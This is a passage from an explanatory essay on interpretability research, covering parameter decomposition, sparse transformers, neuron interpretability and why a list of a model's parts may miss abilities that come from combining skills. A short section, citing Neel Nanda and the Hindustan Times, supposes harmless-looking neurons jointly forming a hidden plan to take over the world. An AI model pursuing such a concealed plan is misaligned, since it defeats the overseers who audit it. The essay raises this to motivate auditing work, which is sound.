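The random strengths make this a stricter test than removing all the unneeded pieces together. Suppose one piece raises the score of "Paris" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so the simpler test would count both as unneeded. The random test will sometimes remove one and keep the other, which changes the output a lot, so the method has to count both as important.

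### What the toy networks showed

Bushnaq and colleagues tried the method on small networks whose mechanisms they knew. One network stored 5 features in 2 dimensions, and another stored 40 in 10. In both, the method found one subcomponent per feature, and each pointed in almost exactly the right direction. The attribution-based method had found similar pieces, but they were about 10% too short.

They then inserted an extra layer that passed its input through unchanged. A transcoder with a growing dictionary could keep dividing such a layer into narrower features. The stochastic method had 20 subcomponents available for a two-dimensional layer of this kind and used only two, the minimum needed to rebuild it. The attribution-based method failed on this network.

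Pieces of the weights are hard to split because all the pieces have to add up to the original weights. Suppose one piece multiplies a number by 3 on every text about maths, and we want to replace it with an "algebra" piece and an "other maths" piece. Each would have to multiply by 3 to do the job alone, but together they would then multiply by 6 instead of 3. If each multiplied by 1.5, they would add up correctly, but the model would need both on every maths text, so the split wouldn't help.

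Another network had to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. Each function used several neurons, and each neuron contributed to several functions. The method split the weights leading into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per function. It identified the weights leading out of the neurons as a single block, which the attribution-based method had divided into 100 parts. It also handled versions of this network with the neurons spread over two or three layers.

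### A small language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It appears to be the largest language model that anyone had decomposed this way by late 2026. Their main change was to supplement random strengths during training with a search for the combination of strengths, within the permitted ranges, that damages the output most. They also added a penalty on subcomponents that the model's output often depends on, because some had been doing two unrelated jobs.

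The method could use up to 38,912 subcomponents for 24 weight matrices and used about 10,000. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each token. A list of 10,000 parts is short enough for a language model to label and for a determined team to read.

However, the list leaves out a good deal of what the model learned. The original model has a loss of 2.71, and all the subcomponents together reach 2.72. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero at each token raises the loss to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after only about 12% of its training. The selected subcomponents could easily fail to reproduce a rare skill that the model learned late.

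The claim that any combination of a model's unneeded pieces can be safely removed is also only partly true. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities. A 20-step search for the most damaging combination found one with a divergence of 0.83, and a 160-step search found one with a divergence of about 25, which means the output was ruined. They argue that complete resistance to such searches isn't necessarily desirable, but they don't claim to know exactly how much resistance is enough.

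The method did well on a test for feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available, and the number active at least once in a million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The number of entries in the decomposition therefore seems to depend on the model rather than on the researcher's choice of size, although two runs could still use equally many subcomponents but not the same ones.

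It is less clear how the decomposition compares with transcoders on accuracy. With the same number of active parts, it damaged the model's predictions less than transcoders trained in the usual way, which is to match each layer's output. But the subcomponents had been trained to match the model's final output. When both methods had the same goal, the advantage disappeared, though the decomposition did better on tests that differed from its training. Its parts were about as easy to interpret as those of ordinary transcoders, as long as the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

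### Why a piece of the weights is closer to a procedure

A "Texas" feature represents a result the model has computed but doesn't include the operation that produced it. A subcomponent of the model's weights is itself an operation, which turns activity along an input direction v into activity along an output direction u. Transcoder features also have input and output directions, but they belong to a second network that may compute the same output differently from the model.

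This is especially useful for attention, which standard attribution graphs hold fixed. QK attributions split a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Parameter decomposition uses pairs of subcomponents instead, one from the weight matrix for the query token and one from the matrix for the key token. Each pair contributes:

(v_q · x_q) × (u_qᵀRu_k) × (v_k · x_k)

The outer factors measure how strongly the two tokens match the subcomponents. The middle factor is the same for every prompt, except that the matrix R depends on the distance between the tokens.

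Bushnaq and colleagues used this to study how the model attends to the previous token. One head does it most, but several others in the same layer do it too, so a catalogue organised by attention head would list this behaviour several times. A single pair of subcomponents was responsible in all of these heads. The pair's middle factor is large at short distances and weak or negative at long ones, and the model needs both subcomponents on more than 96% of tokens. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other had little effect.

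Another pair detects "it" followed by a form of "to be", as in "it is". The researchers also used what they had learned about the subcomponents to edit the model's weights by hand, which changed how it predicts emotions as they intended. This was only a proof of concept, but it is the sort of test a catalogue of procedures should pass.

A subcomponent is still only one step, and adding two numbers or translating a sentence would take many. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping subcomponents but rarely used it. Of the four requirements for a catalogue, parameter decomposition comes closest to meeting the one that entries hold across prompts, because the weights are the same on every prompt. The steady number of subcomponents is encouraging for the requirement that two teams produce the same entries. The hand edit is early evidence that the entries can predict behaviour, at least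 in one small domain. The method doesn't yet meet the coverage requirement, given how much of the model's training the selected subcomponents fail to reproduce. It would also have to work on models at least hundreds of times larger.

### Training a model that is easier to read

Developers could train a model with very few connections instead of taking apart a finished one. *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025), an OpenAI project listed on the interpretability website Neuronpedia, takes this approach. In a weight-sparse transformer, most weights are exactly zero. Developers can enforce this during training by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every update.

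A rough calculation suggests why a model whose weights are mostly zero should have smaller circuits. In a model with a 768-dimensional residual stream, an ordinary neuron takes input from all 768 dimensions. If only one weight in a hundred is non-zero, it takes input from about eight. Tracing a result back through three such steps would then involve about 500 paths instead of 450 million. Researchers can then remove the parts a chosen task doesn't need and may be left with a circuit small enough to draw.

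A sparse model will usually predict text less well than an ordinary model of the same size, because the ordinary model can use any set of weights, including the sparse ones. Making the sparse model larger can compensate, but that takes more computing power, and today's chips are built to multiply full matrices, so they save little time when most of the numbers are zero.

For a catalogue of existing models, the bigger problem is that the sparse model is a different model, and may have learned a different procedure for a skill it shares with Claude or GPT. Even GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, two ordinary models, organise their circuits differently when they identify who received a basketball. Developers also can't set most of a finished model's weights to zero and expect it to keep its skills, because training spread those skills across the weights they removed.

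Within a sparse model, the connections hold across prompts, and a small circuit gives clear, testable predictions. But researchers still have to choose a task before they can find its circuit, so the method doesn't cover the model's full range of skills. Two teams that each train a sparse model could also get different circuits, and, as Turner and colleagues noted, a readable circuit may still be unfaithful.

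### Were neurons readable all along?

Dictionaries became popular because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped establish that view, challenged it in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that most neurons have one central meaning, and that researchers missed it because they had poor tools or stopped looking too soon.

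Cammarata's best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an early image model with a neuron that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together, but he thinks it detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activity the other way. The V-shape label therefore fits cats and cars and also predicts how the neuron responds to other pictures.

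He doesn't claim that every neuron is so tidy. Some acquire related uses during training, which he calls *recursive generalization*. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the texts that activate the neuron after training might conclude that it mixes two unrelated things.

The essay is easier to follow with the structure of a modern neuron in mind. Many current models use neurons that take two readings from the residual stream, g and u, and combine them as follows:

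a = σ(g) × u

The function σ is close to zero when g is strongly negative and close to g when g is strongly positive. In the second case:

a ≈ gu = ¼[(g + u)² − (g − u)²]

The neuron's activation is strongly positive when g + u is large and strongly negative when g − u is large, so each sign corresponds to a different input direction. Mixing the texts for the two signs would make the neuron seem harder to interpret than it is. Cammarata counts the two signs, or *poles*, separately.

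In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Commentators compared the 90% with his 2023 project at OpenAI, which had interpreted only 1.7% of neurons. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in his newsletter that the two numbers aren't comparable, because the earlier one came from GPT-2 XL, a much older model.

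Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with modern tools and judged that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons had one main meaning. The margin of error from sampling is about four percentage points, so the main uncertainty is how he decides what counts as one meaning.

### Is "one main meaning" too loose?

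Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but, as IBTimes UK reports, "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. For instance, a reader could call "iy" and "do it yourself" one meaning with an offshoot, or two meanings connected by a coincidence of spelling.

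Cammarata answers that calling a neuron polysemantic often just means that nobody has found a good explanation for it yet. If a neuron has two or three meanings, he suggests grouping them, because they are similar in how the network uses them. This is reasonable when the similarity leads to new predictions, as the V shape did. Similarity alone is weak evidence, because an imaginative person could probably find something in common between almost any two sets of texts.

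So the dispute depends more on whether a description predicts what the neuron will do than on how many meanings the neuron has. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP layers are divided into many smaller networks, and only a few of them process each token.

Tigges and colleagues first set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each run, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. If weak activations matter little, a description can focus on the strong ones, which are also easier to explain.

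They then looked at what neurons do within circuits, not only at the texts that activate them. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons had caused it and which later neurons used it. They grouped activations with similar causes and effects into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode, or one with far more causal influence than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

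AI agents wrote a description of each neuron by running experiments on it, and the researchers scored the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** Another model used the description to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The description served to predict the neuron's activity token by token. The researchers removed the neuron, put the predicted activity in its place, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. In the high-activation range, it recovered 73% of the damage that was possible to restore.
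- **Writing new text.** The descriptions made it possible to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation score is the most useful because it requires the description to predict when the neuron is active and how strongly, and it measures the effect on the model. Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.10, and the best possible replacement would repair 0.08 of this. Recovering 73% of that 0.08 would repair about 0.058. Detection is an easier test, because a description that mentions only Colorado could distinguish most Colorado passages from random text and still miss the tornadoes. Comparing them with passages about other American states would be a harder test.

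These results answer part of Nanda's objection, because the descriptions do more than group texts after the fact, at least for strong activations. But Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. The 2.9% rise in loss is an average, so rare skills could be damaged without changing it much.

### Many transcoder features are neurons in disguise

If neurons are useful units, we might expect a good dictionary to recover them. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, checked 13 open transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They call a feature a *neuron feature* if its input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

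In late layers, neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but account for around half of all feature activity. In the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, they make up 37% of late-layer features and 83% of the activity. They are often rare in early layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also repeated the test of training twice from different random weights. They did this for transcoders of several sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B:

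| Features in the transcoder | Features that reappeared in a second run | Reappearing features that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Making the dictionary about 30 times larger little more than doubled the number of features that reappeared. Even in a dictionary of a million features, the number that reappeared was barely higher than the layer's 20,480 neuron poles.

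Neuron features also account for most of the transcoder's match to the layer's procedure. The researchers compared how small changes to the input affect the output of the transcoder and of the original layer. The similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for its neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for its other features. In one type of transcoder, many of these other features stayed close to their random starting directions throughout training, which would help explain why they differ between two training runs.

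Work on addition suggests that researchers can find the same procedure using either neurons or dictionary features. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found matching features in transcoders for that model, active on similar grids of number pairs. Removing these features' contributions reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Features that matched less closely didn't have strong causal effects.

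Transcoders, however, did much better than neurons on specific two-word phrases. In 75.6% of 1,500 cases, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the right phrase, compared with almost none for neurons in ordinary models. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each had other uses. The transcoder combined neurons into features that responded specifically to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that some neurons really are polysemantic and that a dictionary can separate their meanings, though they are unsure to what extent the original model represents these finer features.

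Their comparison of sparse replacements also gave mixed results. They kept only the strongest neurons in each layer and trained a linear correction for what was missing. This reproduced the model's final predictions better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. Transcoders evidently capture some activity that has little effect on the next token. For a catalogue of skills, this activity could be irrelevant, or it could include things the model has detected but doesn't act on in ordinary text.

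The study supports only limited conclusions about dictionaries in general. It mainly tested transcoders that treat each layer separately, and some types of transcoder had many stable features that didn't match any neuron. It also considered only strong neuron activations. Over their whole range of activity, neurons were clearly harder to interpret than transcoder features.

### Would a list of neurons be a catalogue?

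Neurons do best on the requirement that two teams produce the same entries, because every team that studies a model starts with the same neurons. The teams may still describe them differently or divide their activity into different modes. Tests on new text show that the descriptions can also hold across prompts if the neuron is strongly active.

Neurons do less well on coverage. Only MLP layers have them, so a list of neurons leaves out how attention moves information between tokens, which parameter decomposition can at least begin to describe. Neurons may also be the wrong size. In the toy network that computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, even a perfect description of every neuron would not have given each function its own entry. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) shows that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as those made of SAE features,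 so a job shared among neurons need not involve an unmanageable number of them. But someone still has to find which neurons work together and what they do together.

Cammarata expects this to become easier as researchers understand more of the network. He compares it to a jigsaw puzzle, where each piece that fits limits where the others can go, and argues that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts one cares about. He calls it highly speculative that this might be most of what interpretability needs.

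The evidence is weakest for the remaining requirement, predicting what a model can do on untested inputs. Tigges and colleagues can predict when a neuron will be active, but a model's skill depends on what many neurons do together. Nanda worries that neurons which each look harmless could still form part of a dangerous plan.

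## Why is a list of a model's parts not yet a list of its abilities?

Nanda's worry applies to any list of parts, whether neurons, dictionary features or pieces of the weights. The Hindustan Times illustrates it with a neuron that recognises pointed objects. That neuron and one that represents socks each look harmless, but when both are active they could be part of a plan to take over the world. Someone could confirm that every description in the list is correct and still not know about the plan.

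### The argument and its count

The argument has three premises:

1. Many of a model's abilities come from combining parts.
2. The possible combinations far outnumber the parts.
3. A description of each part doesn't reveal which combinations the model can carry out.

If all three are true, a complete and accurate list of parts can still leave out many abilities.

To see how large the numbers get, suppose that a catalogue lists 1,000 skills and that a task can draw on any five of them. The number of possible sets is:

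(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion

Testing one set per second would take about 260,000 years. If the order of the skills matters, each set can be arranged in 120 ways, which makes about 990 trillion sequences.

Not every possible combination is an ability, since most sets of five skills have no sensible use together. Many of the useful combinations are also easy to predict. For example, a model that can write limericks and translate into French can probably write a French limerick. The argument holds as long as some combinations are both important and hard to foresee. There are too many combinations to check one at a time, and researchers can't search for a circuit for each one either. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that automated circuit discovery generally can't find a circuit for an algorithm that nobody has specified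 in advance.

How much this matters depends on how well models combine their skills. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) note in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* that if a model couldn't combine skills at all, testing the basic ones would be enough to characterise it. If a model could combine any of its skills, the catalogue would only need to add that every combination is possible. A list of parts is least informative about a model that can combine some skills but not others, and most of the evidence suggests that language models are like this.

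### Evidence that models combine skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) gave a theoretical reason to expect models to combine skills. They started from the scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as its parameters and training text increase, and used a statistical framework to relate the loss to competence on basic language skills. They concluded that competence on tasks requiring several basic skills at once should emerge at nearly the same scale as competence on the individual skills. They used a statistical approach because a mechanistic explanation seemed too difficult, so the theory doesn't identify what in the network combines the skills.

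*Skill-Mix* (2023) tests whether chatbots can combine language skills. The evaluator picks k skills at random from a list of N and asks a chatbot for a short text that uses them all. The number of possible sets grows roughly as Nᵏ. With 100 skills and k = 5, there are about 75 million. Most of these sets will have no example in the training data, so a chatbot that passes consistently must be combining skills instead of repeating a text it has seen.

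*Skill Neologisms* (2026) tested whether skills learned separately can work together. It used two kinds of argument that the small model Llama 3.2 3B handled badly, modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q) and the statistical syllogism (most As are B; this is an A; so it is probably B). A text that uses both might read: "If it rains, the roses drink. It rained, so they drank, and most well-watered roses bloom, so ours probably will." For each skill, the model learned a new token from 300 examples, none of which included the other skill. With both tokens in the prompt, the model was highly accurate on 50 requests that required both skills. However, many of the training examples combined the target skill with one or two further skills, so the model had practised combining skills in general.

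It is hard to be sure that a combination is new to a language model, because nobody can easily check all of its training data. Ramesh and colleagues avoided this problem by training small transformers on artificial data. Each prompt began with tokens that named five functions, followed by six symbols to apply them to. A function either replaced each symbol with another according to a fixed table or rearranged the six symbols. There were four functions for each of the five positions in the sequence of functions, plus one that changed nothing, for a total of 21.

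If each function can appear only in its own position, there are five choices per position and 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. If any function can appear anywhere, there are 21⁵, or about 4 million. Ramesh and colleagues found that transformers trained on very few combinations could carry out an enormous number of new ones. But a model could handle functions outside their usual positions only if its training data included some variety in their order, and models trained on a biased selection of orders failed on some combinations. Two models could therefore know the same 21 functions, while one could perform at most 3,125 combinations and the other millions.

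### The same parts, with and without the ability to combine them

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) produced a similar difference in a real language model by changing only the last stage of its training. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, they taught Llama 3.1 8B a set of 25 functions that alter a string of characters and have meaningless names such as "func_16". They first showed the model each function's definition and collected the worked answers it got right. Then they trained it on these answers without the definitions, so that it had to remember what each name meant.

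Next they trained some copies of this model with reinforcement learning and another to imitate correct solutions. The test problems nested functions, as in func_2(func_16(x)), and used functions that the model had not practised combining.

| Further training | Accuracy on two nested functions | Accuracy on three nested functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
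| Imitation of solved pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The top-row model was about 90% accurate on single functions. The bottom-row model also reached about 15% on four nested functions, although it was trained only on pairs. A catalogue of each model's string functions would have much the same 25 entries for all three, but only one model could solve a fair share of the three-function problems.

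Yuan and colleagues examined the models' answers, not their internal activity. The successful model may combine functions using a feature or circuit that the others lack, and a sufficiently good dictionary might then reveal the difference.

Other researchers dispute that reinforcement learning can teach combination from scratch. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of algebra problems in which each answer fed into the next. Reinforcement learning helped models that had already seen two-part chains in earlier training, but not models that had learned only the separate skills. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, similarly report that models learned to combine programming steps by imitating a few examples that no shortcut could solve. Reinforcement learning then preserved this ability but didn't extend it to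 deeper combinations. By contrast, *Composition-RL* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on pairs of linked problems improved models of several sizes on chains of three.

Models seem to need some practice at combining skills, and for a catalogue this matters more than which stage of training provides it. A list of skills can therefore go out of date even if the skills on it don't change. A developer could catalogue a model, train it a little more on joining steps together, and get many new abilities out of the old parts.

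*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap can be between performing single steps and combining them. Its tasks use data structures such as lists and trees. A single step might be to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed task might then delete position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on single steps and another on composed tasks, using problems of length 5 to 10, and tested both on problems of length up to 30.

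Training on composed tasks generally improved performance on single steps too, but training on single steps did little for composed tasks. The gap was widest on branching tasks, where the model had to compute several intermediate results and later combine them. Both copies of the model were nearly perfect at the single steps. As the problems got longer, the copy trained on single steps soon fell to almost zero on the whole task. The copy trained on composed tasks did much better but also declined sharply.

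Part of the explanation is that errors compound. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and each step depends on the earlier ones, it gets all 30 steps of a task right only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). He and colleagues add that chaining steps produces intermediate results unlike those in single-step training, so the model may be less accurate on them. If so, accuracy measured on isolated steps overstates how reliable each step is in the middle of a task.

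### Steps that the model doesn't write down

Models find it especially hard to combine steps when they have to answer immediately. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with a question of seven short sentences. Three sentences give three people's birth years, three more each say that another person was born in the same year as one of them, and the last asks for a birth year. For example, the text might say that Ben was born in 1962 and that Dora was born in the same year as Ben, then ask when Dora was born.

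Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. No model reliably did better, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. The study found no reliable exception across ordinary transformers, several other designs, different wordings and other two-step questions.

These were research models, which are weaker than today's commercial ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku can evidently take some steps without writing them out, since it identified Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin. But *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) also found this difficulty when it compared methods for answering two-step questions without writing out the reasoning. Most of them were less accurate than written reasoning, although the method it proposed came close.

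A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take before producing a token. It also has to compute any intermediate result early enough for later layers to use it. If it works out only in the last few layers that Dora was born in the same year as Ben, it may have no layers left to look up Ben's year. If it writes this down first, it can read it back and use all its layers for the next step.

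A catalogue could therefore correctly list "finds a stated birth year" and "finds who was born in the same year" for a model that can't answer the question about Dora. The same model might answer it easily if it could write one sentence first, so each entry for a combination of skills would have to specify how much the model may write before answering.

### Procedures spread over text and tools

Ramesh and colleagues found that their small transformers also combined functions better when the models wrote out each intermediate result. Commercial models now often do this for thousands of tokens, which is a problem for methods that explain one token at a time.

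Suppose that a model calculates 47 × 68 by writing:

47 × 60 = 2,820

47 × 8 = 376

2,820 + 376 = 3,196

An attribution graph for the first digit of 3,196 might show the model reading the two numbers above and adding them, but it wouldn't explain why those numbers are there. To reconstruct the procedure, a researcher would also need the graphs for the tokens where the model split 68 into 60 and 8 and where it set up the addition. The text connects these steps by storing the intermediate results until the model uses them.

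When a model writes out its steps, anyone can read them, but the text may leave some out, just as Haiku chose "rabbit" as a rhyme without writing down its plan. A full account of the procedure would need both the text and the internal computation. The procedure might also contain no unusual parts. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers could take the same steps as multiplying two-digit numbers, repeated many more times, so no single graph would show whether the model can keep track of its place until the end.

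Tools move even more of the procedure outside the network. A *harness* is the program around a language model that controls what text the model sees and carries out the model's instructions, for example by running code. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies a harness called a recursive language model, which stores a long document outside the model's input. The model then writes code that cuts the document into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model, and combines the answers.

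They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B in this harness on short tasks and tested it on longer ones. In a retrieval task, the training texts had 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, and the test texts had 2 to 4 million. Performance on the long tasks mostly followed performance on the short ones. When the same model received the whole text directly, it often did better in training but much worse on the longer tests.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by what each copy of the model receives. If a task is to label thousands of short texts and answer a question about the totals, each copy still gets only a few texts, however long the full list is, so every call to the model is familiar even though the whole task is new. When each piece had a known correct label, the copies were about as accurate on long tasks as on short ones. The model could also apply a strategy from one domain to another, for instance from sorting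 questions by type to identifying spam.

An attribution graph for one of these calls would explain how the model labels a text. The totals come from ordinary code, and the ability to handle millions of tokens comes from the model and the harness working together. A developer could add such an ability by improving the harness, without changing any of the model's features. A catalogue of what the model can do would therefore be incomplete for the system people use, even if it covered everything inside the network.

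### Does computability theory rule out a complete catalogue?

Some researchers might go further and argue that a complete catalogue is impossible even in principle. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) takes it as known that language models have universal expressive power. The relevant theorems compare transformers with Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape and can run any program that an ordinary computer can. With suitable weights, precise enough numbers and an unlimited scratchpad (text that the model writes and later reads back), a transformer can imitate any Turing machine by writing out its steps, a property called *Turing completeness*.

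By Rice's theorem, no method can take an arbitrary program and always determine whether it computes a particular function. The same limit applies to an ideal transformer that can run any program. No catalogue of its parts, however detailed, would give us a general method for answering every question of this kind about every prompt.

This has limited bearing on real models. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them, and the models that failed the question about Dora illustrate the difference. Real models also have a limited context, so they can receive only a finite number of prompts, and every run has to stop at some point. In principle, one could answer any question about a model's outputs by running it on every prompt, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of just 20 tokens, far too many to run. The obstacle is the amount of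 computation, which a good description of the model could reduce.

Turing completeness also doesn't prevent us from understanding a particular program. Python is Turing complete, yet programmers can prove that a given sorting program works. Anyone can determine whether Haiku can add two numbers below 100 by running 10,000 prompts, one for each pair. So computability theory rules out a method that answers every question about an unlimited machine, but it does not rule out a catalogue for tasks of limited length.

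### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Even when an answer exists, it might take too long to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied this problem in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* for MLPs, which transformers contain as layers. They defined a *sufficient circuit* as a set of neurons that reproduces the network's output without the rest of the network, and asked how hard it is to find one with at most a given number of neurons.

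Trying every set would take far too long, because even a network with 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, of them. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest circuit is *NP-complete* for a single input. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to such a problem, but nobody knows an efficient method that always finds one, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and accepting an approximately smallest circuit doesn't make it easy.

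An entry in a catalogue should hold for more than one input. When Adolfi and colleagues required the circuit to match the network on all possible inputs, the problem moved into a class that computer scientists believe is even harder, where even a proposed circuit is hard to check. If a network has 50 inputs that can each be 0 or 1, the circuit might differ from the network in any of about 10¹⁵ cases. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why a circuit can look faithful on a set of test prompts and then fail on others.

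Finding neurons that respond to a concept is easy. A computer can run the network on a set of inputs that contain the concept and a set that don't, then keep the neurons that are active only on the first set. With 100 neurons and 1,000 inputs, this takes 100,000 comparisons. In this simplified setting, listing parts takes little computation, but finding the smallest set of parts that do a job together can take an enormous amount.

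These results are about the worst case. School timetabling is also hard in general, but schools manage it every year. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes their circuits easier to find, although they think the evidence so far is against it. They also suggest that methods for other well-studied NP-complete problems could help with circuits for single inputs.

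Researchers can also look for a less demanding kind of circuit, which Adolfi and colleagues call *quasi-minimal*. It reproduces the output on a given input and contains at least one neuron whose removal changes that output. Researchers can find one by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. For 100 neurons, this takes at most 100 runs. The circuit may contain many neurons it doesn't need, but it still shows where to intervene. Adolfi and colleagues think a popular automatic method works because it finds circuits of roughly this kind.

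The complexity results are a reason to doubt that a general algorithm could extract the smallest correct circuit for every skill in a large model. They don't rule out good entries for tasks as small as adding two numbers below 100, because researchers can also check a proposed circuit for such a task on every input.

### A grammar instead of a list

Defenders of catalogues can answer the argument from combinations by listing the parts and the rules for combining them, rather than the combinations themselves. English has a finite vocabulary and a finite set of grammatical rules, but there is no longest English sentence. We can say "the dog that chased the cat", then "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", and continue for as long as we like, using the same rule each time. A grammar and dictionary of English can be complete without listing these sentences. Similarly, a table of 100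 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying are enough to add numbers of any length.

A catalogue could likewise list a model's parts and the rules the model uses to combine them. It would then need only 1,000 entries and some rules to cover the 8.25 trillion sets of five skills. On this view, the argument from combinations shows only that a list of parts isn't enough by itself.

Some of the evidence for combination also supports this reply. Ramesh and colleagues concluded from probes and attention patterns in their small transformers that the attention layers select which function to apply and the MLP layers carry it out. If so, a short description of the 21 functions and one mechanism for selecting them covers up to 4 million combinations. Yuan and colleagues found that practice at nesting string functions also helped a model with Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers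 to reach a target. The model had learned the basic skills for Countdown but had never practised combining them, yet it solved 35% of the problems at the third level of difficulty. So combining steps may partly be a general skill, which a catalogue could describe once instead of separately for each domain.

Besides a rule for joining parts, a grammar of skills would need to predict how often the model gets each combination right. The simplest way is to multiply the accuracies of the parts. For Yuan and colleagues' model that practised only single functions, 90% accuracy on one function would give 81% on two and 73% on three. The real figures were below 25% and near zero. The model that practised pairs scored 64% on two functions, which under this rule implies 80% on each. That would give 51% on three and 41% on four, but the model scored 27% and about 15%. Multiplying therefore overestimates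 accuracy even for a model that has learned to combine functions.

A better rule would have to account for how the parts fit together. He and colleagues found that training on single steps hardly helped when a model had to switch between insertions and deletions. The kinds of skill may matter too, since *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) suggests that two rhetorical skills or two logical ones may be easier to combine than one of each.

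The arrangement of the steps can matter even when the steps themselves are the same. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, followed models as they learned Countdown and sorted their solutions by shape. Take these two ways of reaching 36:

((6 − 2) + 8) × 3

3 × (8 + (6 − 2))

The two expressions use the same numbers and operations and have the same depth. In the second, the nested part is on the right, and Park and colleagues found that models remained unreliable on expressions with this shape, possibly because a model writing from left to right has to commit to "3 ×" before it has written the rest of the solution. The models also learned shallow, balanced expressions, such as (6 + 3) × (8 − 4), before deep, unbalanced ones.

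Even a perfect set of rules for combining skills might not reveal the abilities people most want to know about. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine every legal game, but nobody has worked out from them whether White can force a win. Similarly, a grammar of skills might make it easy to check whether a model can find a flaw and then write an exploit for it, but hard to find the most dangerous thing the model can do. Chess programs still play extremely well without solving the game, by searching through millions of positions. A security team with accurate rules could search for combinations of skills that end in a working attack, without having to think of each combination first.

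Researchers have only fragments of such a grammar so far. In a notation from He and colleagues, each task is a diagram of skills, with arrows from each step to the steps that need its result. But the diagrams describe the tasks, not the model's internal computation. Function vectors do come from a model's internals, and Todd and colleagues found a simple rule for combining them. They could sometimes make the vector for a new task by adding and subtracting the vectors for other tasks, but they had to run the model to learn which of the new vectors worked.

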